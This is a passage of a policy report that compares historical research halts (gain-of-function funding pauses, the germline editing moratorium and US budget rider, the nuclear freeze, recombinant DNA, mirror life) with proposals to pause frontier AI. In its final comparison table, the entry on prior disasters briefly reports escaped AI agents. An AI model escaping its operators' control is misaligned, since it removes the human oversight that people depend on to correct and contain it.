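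Supporters of the research emphasized that viruses undergo similar changes in nature, where no safety rules apply. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the NSABB, called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist" and wanted scientists to stay a step ahead of it. Knowing which changes make a virus dangerous could help officials recognize a threat and prepare vaccines. Kawaoka thought these benefits outweighed the risks, and Denison said such experiments were important for developing animal models of diseases like MERS.

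Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, argued that the promised benefits had not yet appeared. That was a fair criticism of claims that the work was urgent. It was a weaker criticism of the research in general, because basic science often takes longer than five years to produce anything useful, and the government had withheld funding for more than half of those five years.

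### The review framework of December 2017

The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework for reviewing risky proposals before funding them. According to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, this completed the deliberations the government had begun in 2014. The condition for ending the pause had formally been met, but critics and supporters still disagreed about whether the research was safe.

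Under the framework, a funding agency first had to identify any project reasonably expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A group of HHS experts then judged the project by eight criteria, including that no equally effective and less risky method existed and that the potential benefits justified the risks.

Francis Collins, the NIH director, did not consider this a particularly significant change, because the agency had already been approving some projects case by case. Lipsitch called it "a small step forward" but thought a proper review should reject such experiments, and he wanted the moratorium extended to privately funded work. Ebright objected that the framework did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks.

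HHS lists only three projects that went through the review. Two had their gain-of-function funding redirected to other research during the pause. The reviewers accepted both with changes, and the NIH released the funds in 2019. The reviewers also accepted part of the third project, but the NIH chose to fund safer alternatives instead.

The small number of reviews could mean that very little research was dangerous, or that agencies rarely referred projects. The agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else would review it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that HHS had not defined "reasonably anticipated" clearly enough for agencies to apply it consistently.

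### COVID-19 and the party divide

The Obama administration imposed the 2014 pause and the Trump administration lifted it, both with little partisan conflict. COVID-19 made the research a partisan issue. The NIH had funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that paid for bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where the pandemic began. Nobody has shown that this research caused the pandemic, and scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals.

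In Senate hearings in 2021, the Kentucky Republican Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci denied it. They disagreed partly over definitions, since work could be gain-of-function research in the broad sense without meeting the narrower test that the NIH used for funding.

Pollsters have rarely asked about the research itself, and none seems to have tracked support for halting it. The closest evidence is polling on the origin of COVID-19. In an Economist/YouGov poll in early 2023, about two-thirds of Americans thought the virus had definitely or probably come from a Chinese laboratory, including a small majority of Democrats and a much larger majority of Republicans. People who believe this have a reason to want stricter rules, but the pollsters did not ask whether they did.

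In May 2023, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, signed a law banning research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The ban applies to everyone doing such research in the state, whoever funds it, so it includes private research that federal policy did not cover. But a researcher can avoid the ban by moving to Georgia. No prosecutions or court orders under the law seem to have been reported. Republican legislators in Wisconsin, where Kawaoka works, proposed a ban the same year, but it did not become law.

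The Biden administration tightened the federal rules in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), COVID-19 and concern about the Wuhan research prompted the change, but the new policy was narrower than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about risky projects. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health cited other experts who called it the clearest set of rules in the world but urged Congress to extend it to research without federal money.

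Universities and other institutions had a year to prepare for the policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

The clearest case of punishment also came out of the Wuhan dispute. HHS suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in 2024 and, in January 2025, barred it from receiving more for five years, citing failures to monitor and report on the research. EcoHealth denied wrongdoing. The government could punish EcoHealth this way because it was an American nonprofit that depended on federal money, but it had no comparable power over the Wuhan laboratory beyond refusing to fund it.

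### The suspension of 2025

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready. In it, Trump blamed the Biden administration for weak oversight. Research on any infectious agent or toxin could count as dangerous if it involved one of seven listed outcomes, such as increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or re-creating an extinct one, and could have significant consequences for society.

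The NIH stopped accepting applications for such research two days later. In June it said it would terminate or suspend existing projects, and its staff drew up a list. They then removed projects they judged not to be dangerous, but the agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered a temporary pause for the whole list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

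The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were suspended, nearly twice the 2014 figure. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In 2014 officials decided case by case and exempted almost half the projects, whereas in 2025 they suspended every project that might qualify and planned to review them later. The 2025 approach is less likely to miss a dangerous experiment but interrupts more research with little pandemic risk.

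Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Several other scientists thought its wording too broad, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

### The rules in late 2026

The new policy was due within 120 days of the order but took 441 days. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, permanently bars federal funding for research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. By this report's definitions, the policy turned a conditional moratorium on funding into a ban, although officials must review it at least every four years.

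Research that might meet the definition can still get funding if an independent government body first confirms that it does not. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals are covered, and the body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to payment, so false statements could lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

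Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. It is unclear whether the agencies met their deadlines. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and review process are in place. The NIH has separately proposed new safety rules for all biohazards and took public comments on them until 19 October.

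The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad definitions could stop work the country needs to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general, according to Huxiu. Lipsitch said that agencies could implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His doubts are harder to dismiss as a defense of scientists' funding because he has wanted stricter controls for years.

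### How quickly a funder can stop research

| Halt | Who imposed it | What prompted it | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | The researchers | Dispute over two bird flu papers | 60 days | About a year |
| October 2014 | The White House, through federal funders | Accidents at government laboratories | Under a year | 38 months |
| May 2025 | The president, through federal funders | COVID-19 and distrust of existing oversight | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | At least 16 months, then a funding ban |

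The federal halts were quick largely because one funder could impose them. In 2014 the government stopped releasing money on the day it announced the pause, without the bill and votes that steps 3 to 5 of this report's scale involve. Congress has been much slower. In June 2025 Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* (2025), a one-page bill to give Trump's order the force of law. It does not appear to have passed.

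Central funding can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers stopped just as quickly in 2012 without an order. They were a small group who knew one another and feared that governments would impose worse restrictions. Few people had much to lose from the halts, either. The 2014 pause affected 21 projects and no major industry.

A funder can also reverse its decision quickly. NIH ended the 2014 pause just by issuing a notice, and an executive order set aside the 2024 policy before it took effect. Another president could end the 2026 ban the same way unless Congress writes it into law.

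### Private and foreign research

The federal halts mostly did not apply to researchers without federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal policy generally does not regulate private research, apart from rules on possessing, using and transferring certain listed pathogens and toxins. Trump's 2025 order set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding and a proposal for any new laws the strategy required. More than 14 months later, the new policy stated in a footnote that stopping all such research would require further legislation, and assigned a working group to explore the options.

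The government's influence extends beyond the projects it funds. Under the 2026 policy, a university that receives any federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences research, including privately funded work, for gain-of-function projects and report them to its main federal funder every year. The policy only "strongly encourages" companies with no federal money to do similar checks, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for funding.

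The United States can restrict research abroad by withholding funding, but scientists with other funders can continue. Fouchier restarted some of his Dutch research in 2013 because he had other funders. The 2014 pause still held up bird flu proposals of his that the NIH had already approved, and when the pause ended he was still hoping to resubmit them. The 2026 policy bars federal money for life sciences research in countries the government considers a concern, such as China. This keeps American money out of Chinese laboratories, but the government also loses the influence that came with it.

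Nobody seems to have counted the gain-of-function experiments that private or foreign funders supported between 2014 and 2017. The pause may have reduced the worldwide risk of an accident, or it may have moved some of the work to places American officials could not inspect.

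## The moratorium on human germline editing

The US government halted gain-of-function research by withholding funding, so scientists with other funders could often continue. The halt on human germline editing also covers private clinics and companies, and it has been in force in the United States since 2015.

Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in a way that descendants can inherit. Somatic editing, which doctors already do, changes only a patient's own body cells. In 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). A mistake in editing an embryo could affect every cell of the resulting child, and later that child's own children, while a mistake in somatic editing harms one patient.

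The moratorium mostly applies to starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Several countries, including the United States and Britain, let scientists edit embryos in the lab as long as nobody implants them.

### Who might need it, and why it is hard to check

Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can avoid it without editing. If the disease requires two faulty copies of a gene and each parent carries one, about a quarter of their embryos will have the disease. A fertility clinic can test the embryos and implant a healthy one. Testing can't help if both parents have two faulty copies, because every embryo will then be affected.

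Such couples are rare. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen US births a year. That is at most about one for every 8,000 US births from in vitro fertilization (IVF), which numbered about 96,000 in 2023. The need may be greater elsewhere. A 2020 report by American and British scientific academies estimated that beta thalassemia, a blood disorder, might affect up to 200 such couples in India, and sickle cell disease possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa.

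The main technical problem is that CRISPR may edit some of an embryo's cells and not others, which biologists call mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If a tenth of the cells had a harmful error and the clinic tested five at random, it would miss the error

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent

of the time. Newer methods, called base editing and prime editing, change DNA without cutting through both strands and make fewer errors, but they don't remove the need to check cells that nobody can safely take out.

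### The calls of 2015 and the budget rider

In March 2015 Edward Lanphier, who chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a gene and cell therapy industry group, argued in *Nature* with four colleagues that scientists should not edit human embryos even for research. They worried that a public outcry would hold back somatic treatments. A week later in *Science*, a group including CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna strongly discouraged clinical use of germline editing but wanted research to continue. Two members of that group, David Baltimore and Paul Berg, had helped organize the 1975 Asilomar conference.

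The first international summit on human gene editing met in Washington that December. Its organizers concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that a proposed use was appropriate. This conditional moratorium, like the later Statement on Superintelligence, named nobody to judge whether such a consensus existed.

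*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reviews statements by professional bodies and finds that most opposed heritable editing for the time being, but only some favored a formal moratorium. A committee of the US National Academies was among the few to tentatively support heritable editing under strict conditions.

Within weeks of the summit, Congress gave the American halt legal force through a rider, a provision attached to a spending bill. Representative Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, had proposed it. The rider bars the FDA from even acknowledging an application for an embryo-editing trial. The version for fiscal year 2026, in *119th Congress Public Law 37*, treats such an application as "deemed to have not been received". A company can normally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objects, so if Congress had only stopped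 the FDA from reviewing embryo-editing trials, they might have gone ahead by default.

The rider expires with each spending law, so Congress has to keep renewing it. Being part of spending laws has probably helped it survive, because its supporters do not need to pass a separate bill and its opponents have to get it out of legislation that funds the government.

House Democrats tried to drop the rider in May 2019, when a subcommittee left it out of its draft bill. Some wanted to allow mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to avoid diseases caused by DNA outside the cell nucleus. Britain had legalized the technique in 2015, but the FDA interpreted the rider as blocking it. The full committee restored the rider less than two weeks later. The rider's opponents had a specific medical reason to change it, but they acted only six months after news of the first edited children.

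### The edited children in China

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018, just before the second international summit, held in Hong Kong, that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling the gene CCR5. Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent a father from infecting a child by washing his sperm, so the girls faced the risks of editing for little benefit.

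A third edited child was born later. He Jiankui spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan (then about $430,000) for violating medical regulations, according to Scientific American. At the time, China restricted heritable editing only through guidelines, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes as less enforceable than laws. Prosecutors relied on the general offense of practicing medicine illegally. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a separate crime. Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, reports that He Jiankui is free and doing gene-editing research again, without government support.

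The case shows that the halt could do little to prevent a violation. A small team with widely available tools went ahead in secret, and several foreign scientists who knew of He's plans did not warn the public. But his punishment has probably deterred others, since no one appears to have announced another edited child.

The apparent health of the twins is very weak evidence that embryo editing is safe, though a researcher named Saha told Scientific American that some people have taken it as evidence of safety. Outside scientists have not been able to examine the three edited children properly, and even if editing seriously harmed one child in three, there would be a 30 percent chance that all three would be healthy.

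### The proposed global moratorium of 2019

The organizers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He's work but did not ask for a longer halt. They thought clinical trials were still too risky, but said it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" toward them, as quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and 15 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. Under their proposal, governments would voluntarily pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, judged the use justified and found broad agreement among its own people. Laboratory research could continue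 throughout.

Doudna did not sign the proposal because she preferred strict regulation that would prevent clinical use until the outstanding issues were resolved. She objected that a moratorium would last indefinitely and offer no path to responsible use. The proposal suggested a length and included such a path, so her objection applied better to moratoria in general than to this one. Enforcement was a more serious difficulty, because He Jiankui had already ignored his country's guidelines and a voluntary promise between governments would not have stopped him.

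Governments never jointly adopted the moratorium. But when the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans in 2019 to implant edited embryos, Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he does not seem to have gone ahead. National authorities could stop a scientist who announced his plans in advance, even without a global agreement.

### National laws

In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant laws, guidelines or treaty commitments, according to *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and no country explicitly permitted it. Five of the 75 allowed possible exceptions: Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates.

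About 71 percent of the countries surveyed had a prohibition, but the count is weak evidence of enforcement. An earlier survey of 39 countries, cited in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, found 25 with bans in legislation and four, including China, with bans only in guidelines. It classed nine others as ambiguous. Many laws predate modern gene editing and don't mention it, so courts must decide whether the older wording applies.

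Several of the prohibitions are older than CRISPR. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 forbids medical interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants, and about 30 European countries have ratified it. The halt therefore started with an advantage, since scientists in 2015 were largely asking people to respect an existing norm.

A binding worldwide agreement would be harder. Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019), in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, attribute the variation in national rules to differences in values, ethics and health care needs. For example, a country with many sickle cell patients might weigh the benefits differently from one with few.

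### The ten-year moratorium and the position in late 2026

At the third international summit, in London in March 2023, the organizers were more cautious than they had been in Hong Kong. They said that researchers had not shown germline editing to be safe and effective, and that societal discussion and policy debate had not concluded.

On 27 May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on human germline editing. ISCT (2025) listed their concerns as the lack of safety evidence, the small number of uses as other therapies improve, and the absence of a global ethical consensus. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading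 Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) recommends backing it with stronger legal prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials.

That November the three bodies repeated the call in response to new companies, but they gave a different account of when the moratorium should end. Heritable editing should remain off-limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical reason and proof of safety over several generations, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). The bodies wanted long-term data from monkeys or other primates first. Since monkeys take several years to mature, studying several generations could easily take more than ten years.

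In August 2026, Smith and Hunt argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* against heritable editing for "at least the next 10 years". Tim Hunt heads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. Ten years from that date would end in 2036 rather than 2035, so the ten years seem to be a minimum whose end date can move, not a fixed term.

| Date | Who | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
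| March 2015 | Lanphier and four colleagues | All editing of human embryos | No date given |
| December 2015 | Organizers of the first summit | Clinical use | Proof of safety and broad consensus |
| December 2015 | US Congress | FDA consideration of trials | The end of each spending law |
| March 2019 | Lander and 17 others | Clinical use worldwide | Perhaps five years, then national decisions |
| May 2025 | Three gene therapy bodies | Clinical use worldwide | Ten years |
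| November 2025 | The same three bodies | Clinical use worldwide | Governance, medical need and safety over generations |

The American rider remains in force in early December 2026 because the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) extends the FDA's funding under the previous year's conditions, but only until 11 December. The House passed the stopgap by 370 votes to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

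Congress will probably renew the rider again. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House kept it in the full-year spending bill it passed in June. If Congress passes another short extension instead, the decision could fall to the Democratic House that takes office in January. House Democrats tried to drop the rider in 2019.

### Public opinion on disease and enhancement

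Poll results depend heavily on what the editing is for. In 2018 Pew Research Center asked Americans whether changing a baby's genetic characteristics was "an appropriate use of medical technology" or took technology too far. It asked separately about treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, reducing the risk of disease later in life, and making the baby more intelligent. In 2019 and 2020 it asked people in 20 countries a similar question, with "misuse of technology" as the alternative. In 2016 Harvard and the health news site STAT asked Americans whether changing the genes of unborn babies should be legal.

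| Poll | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STAT and Harvard, US, 2016 | Reduce the risk of serious diseases | 65% wanted it illegal |
| STAT and Harvard, US, 2016 | Improve intelligence or physical traits | 83% wanted it illegal |
| Pew, US, 2018 | Treat a serious disease present at birth | 72% appropriate |
| Pew, US, 2018 | Reduce the lifetime risk of a serious disease | 60% appropriate |
| Pew, US, 2018 | Make the baby more intelligent | 19% appropriate |
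| Pew, 20 countries, 2019–2020 | Treat a serious disease present at birth | Median of 70% appropriate |
| Pew, 20 countries, 2019–2020 | Make the baby more intelligent | Median of 14% appropriate |

Opposition to enhancement is strong in both American polls. Opinion on editing to reduce disease risk is much less settled, since 60 percent thought it was appropriate in one poll and 65 percent wanted it to be illegal in the other. The polls were two years apart, but the wording probably matters more, because "medical technology" sounds more like treatment than "changing the genes of unborn babies" does.

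Gene editing to treat disease also has more public support than the research it would require. Undark reports that in the 20-country survey, majorities in every country approved of treating a serious disease present at birth, but majorities in 16 called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Sam Riedijk, a psychologist who runs public discussions of the subject in the Netherlands, told the magazine that surveys can be a flawed guide because answers depend on how the questions are framed.

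In a 2021 Pew survey, 30 percent of Americans said that gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease would be a good idea for society, 30 percent said it would be a bad idea, and 39 percent were unsure. Only the STAT and Harvard poll shows majority support for the current halt, which covers editing to prevent disease as well as editing for enhancement. Judging by Pew's 2018 figures, a campaign to allow editing only for severe inherited diseases might well start with majority support.

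### Why the halt has lasted

Little money has been at stake in the moratorium. Embryo testing already meets most of the medical need, so a company that edited embryos only for couples whose embryos were all affected would have very few American customers. The established gene therapy industry benefits from the halt, because a child badly harmed by germline editing could turn the public against somatic treatments. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose more than 400 members include many biotechnology companies, has campaigned for the halt.

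The taboo also has unusually broad support, including from groups that disagree about abortion and much else. Some religious conservatives object to creating or destroying embryos for research. Many disability advocates and people on the left fear a return of eugenics, with societies deciding which kinds of people should be born. *‘Clamour to tinker with human germline must be resisted’*, an article by the Christian Institute, a British campaign group, cited a warning against lifting the ban from the left-leaning Guardian.

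Existing regulators made the rule easier to impose. Testing a medical product on people already required FDA permission, so Congress did not need to create an agency or define a new class of company. Fertility doctors who break the rule could also lose their licenses. Patent owners add some private control. The Broad Institute, which licenses several CRISPR technologies, told Undark that its licenses prohibit using the technologies for human germline modification.

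A shortage of capable laboratories explains less. He Jiankui needed only a small team, and one entrepreneur has estimated that embryo editing could eventually cost as little as a few thousand dollars. But producing a child also requires eggs, a fertility clinic, willing parents and a nine-month pregnancy, so more people can refuse or report the work than could with a laboratory experiment alone.

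### What could end it

The technical case for waiting is getting weaker. In June 2026, The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* reported that a newer technique may make engineering embryos possible. Researchers at Columbia University and the company Genomic Prediction have reported efficient and precise base editing in human embryos, although Dieter Egli, who leads the Columbia lab, cautioned that such tools had not been extensively tested in embryos. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, who helped organize all three summits, told Undark that the technology was not safe enough yet but was "definitely getting there".

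Estimates of how long this will take vary widely. At a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, said that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises the start-up Preventive, estimated three to five years that month. The three gene therapy bodies expect the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade. All three estimates could be right, because Berry was describing how soon someone could do it, while the others were describing how soon it might be safe.

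Successful somatic treatments could also increase demand for germline editing. Patients who receive them can still pass their mutations to their children (KSL, *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*). Two people successfully treated for sickle cell disease could live long enough to have children together, and every embryo they produced would have the disease.

Bioethicists have also begun to question the reasons for the prohibition. Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that ways of reversing edits undermine the prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Reversibility would help with the objection that mistakes could spread through later generations, but it would do less for a first child already harmed by the original edit.

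Several companies have formed since 2025 to pursue embryo editing. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have both closed, blaming money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) reported that Preventive and Origin Genomics were still pursuing it in May 2026. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, now runs Origin, which is testing its technology on cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Origin says it will operate only in the United States, where it can't begin a clinical trial unless Congress drops the rider.

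Business Standard (2025) reported that Preventive has raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Preventive says it will not begin human trials until it has established safety. A reporter told KQED that the company's executives had privately said they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease, but its founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate.

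These investors will probably need a bigger market than the few couples who can't use embryo testing. Amato suggests that editing could eventually help couples who produce few embryos, only some of them healthy. Others openly want enhancement. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that germline modification was "only for enhancement", because testing already deals with most disease. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose group organized the meeting, hopes more intelligent future generations could help humanity survive advanced AI. Scientists doubt that editing would do much for intelligence, which depends on a great many genes as well as upbringing. Enhancement is the largest potential market, but it is also the use the public most firmly rejects.

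The biologist Aleksei Mikhalchenko told Undark of rumors at the Berkeley meeting that the prohibitions on embryo editing could be removed. So far Trump has signed spending laws that keep the rider, but companies may not need to wait for Congress. Preventive has looked at the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries whose prohibitions Baylis and colleagues found to have possible exceptions. The rider governs only how the FDA handles applications for American trials, so a couple could have an embryo edited and implanted abroad, then return home without the FDA's involvement.

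## What earlier halts suggest and what forecasters expect

Unlike gain-of-function research and germline editing, AI is part of an arms race and a large industry. Its closest precedent is probably the early-1980s campaign to freeze the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, which also asked a US president to give up a buildup if a rival power did the same.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Several peace groups were already asking the United States to stop alone. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told activists the great majority of Americans would support their demand if it applied to both countries.

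She was right about public opinion. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent and opposition of 20 percent, almost the same as in six polls the year before. Among people who took a side, 78 percent were in favor (72 / 92), which is within the range pollsters found for a six-month AI pause in April 2023.

The nuclear freeze campaign began with local votes, as the fight over data centers did. In November 1980, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts approved a freeze. In 1982 it was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, which together covered about a third of American voters. It lost in only one state and three localities. Unlike many votes against data centers, which are not about AI itself, these votes were directly about the weapons. But the referendums were nonbinding, as a Macmillan textbook notes, so voters could approve them without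 giving anything up.

The House rejected an immediate nuclear freeze by two votes in 1982. After that year's elections, CBS found that 55 percent of new House members favored a freeze, compared with 49 percent of incumbents, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982). In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that it was nonbinding, and that Reagan's supporters had amended it so that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. Reagan still refused to support it, NZPA's *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* reported.

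The Republican Senate voted 58 to 40 that October to set aside Edward Kennedy's freeze proposal (Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*) and signaled its support for Reagan's alternative, a "build-down" (The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983)). Kennedy tried again a year later and lost 55 to 42 (Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654*). By then the Democratic Party had put the freeze in its platform, but Reagan won 49 states the next month. The freeze reached step 4 of the six-step scale in about five years and went no further.

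Opponents of the freeze also used the word in a rival resolution that the White House helped draft. That resolution put no limits on new weapons until both sides had agreed to cut their arsenals to equal levels. It had 61 Senate sponsors, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. A future Congress could do the same with AI by passing a "pause" that begins only after China has accepted its terms.

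The campaign may have had more success against particular weapons. In December 1982 Congress held up money to manufacture the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the freeze movement with prompting this vote and said that no modern president had previously lost a vote over a major weapons program.

Historians disagree about whether the campaign helped bring about later treaties. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 cut long-range weapons. Wittner gives the movement much of the credit. Weeks after senators announced the freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.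 Gorbachev met leaders of the freeze campaign and said his policies had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations.

Other explanations for the treaties are Reagan's military buildup and Gorbachev's need to spend less on weapons. The timing partly supports these explanations, because the campaign was already fading when Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The treaties also reduced arsenals, which Reagan had said he preferred to freezing them. The campaign probably pushed Reagan toward negotiating, but he had no willing partner until the Soviet leadership changed. A failed AI bill could have a similar delayed effect, but that would also depend on who governs in Beijing.

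Part of the freeze became law in 1992, when Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American nuclear tests. Mark Hatfield, the Oregon Republican who had introduced the freeze resolution with Kennedy ten years earlier, helped write the moratorium.

### Recombinant DNA and mirror life

In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The experiments would have given bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or joined the DNA of animal viruses to bacterial DNA. No scientist seems to have ignored the request. At the Asilomar conference seven months later, about 140 scientists agreed that most of the work could restart, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

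In 1976, the NIH turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied and stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. The disasters people had feared did not happen, and the NIH later relaxed its rules.

The pause came before there was much of an industry to resist it. Genentech, one of the first companies to commercialize recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976. AI companies, by contrast, already had products on the market when the Future of Life Institute published its letter in 2023.

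Biologists have recently tried to stop a technology before anyone can build it. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, but all known life uses the same version of each main building block. A "mirror" bacterium would be built from the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural predators. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support such work, unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. Their proposal would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, some of which could make longer-lasting drugs.

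This is a conditional moratorium on something that does not exist, like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. Some of the 38 had hoped to build mirror cells, which made their warning more credible. But they thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to give up an experiment that was about to succeed. Several AI companies, however, say they are close to superintelligence and have raised money to build it.

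### How the cases compare with AI

| | Gain-of-function research | Germline editing | Nuclear freeze | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the work | Funders, for work they pay for | Medical regulators and clinics | US and Soviet governments | Researchers and funders | Researchers and funders | A few companies; US and Chinese governments |
| Profit at stake | Little | Little so far | Large, for weapons makers | Little in 1974 | Almost none | Very large |
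| Military value | Limited; a treaty bans biological weapons | Very low | Very high | Limited | Limited | High |
| Ease of checking | Hard in private labs | Hard before a birth | Missiles easy to count, warhead production harder | Hard | Hard, but few labs are capable | Data centers visible, their work hidden |
| Prior disaster | Lab accidents; role in COVID-19 disputed | None before 2015 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None | None | Escaped AI agents, no known mass deaths |
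| Existing regulator | Mostly funders | Yes | None over both countries | None at first | None specific to it | Testing bodies, mostly without power to stop work |
| Public support for a halt | Rarely polled | Depends on the purpose | About 72% | Rarely polled | Little known | Mostly 51–69% for a pause |

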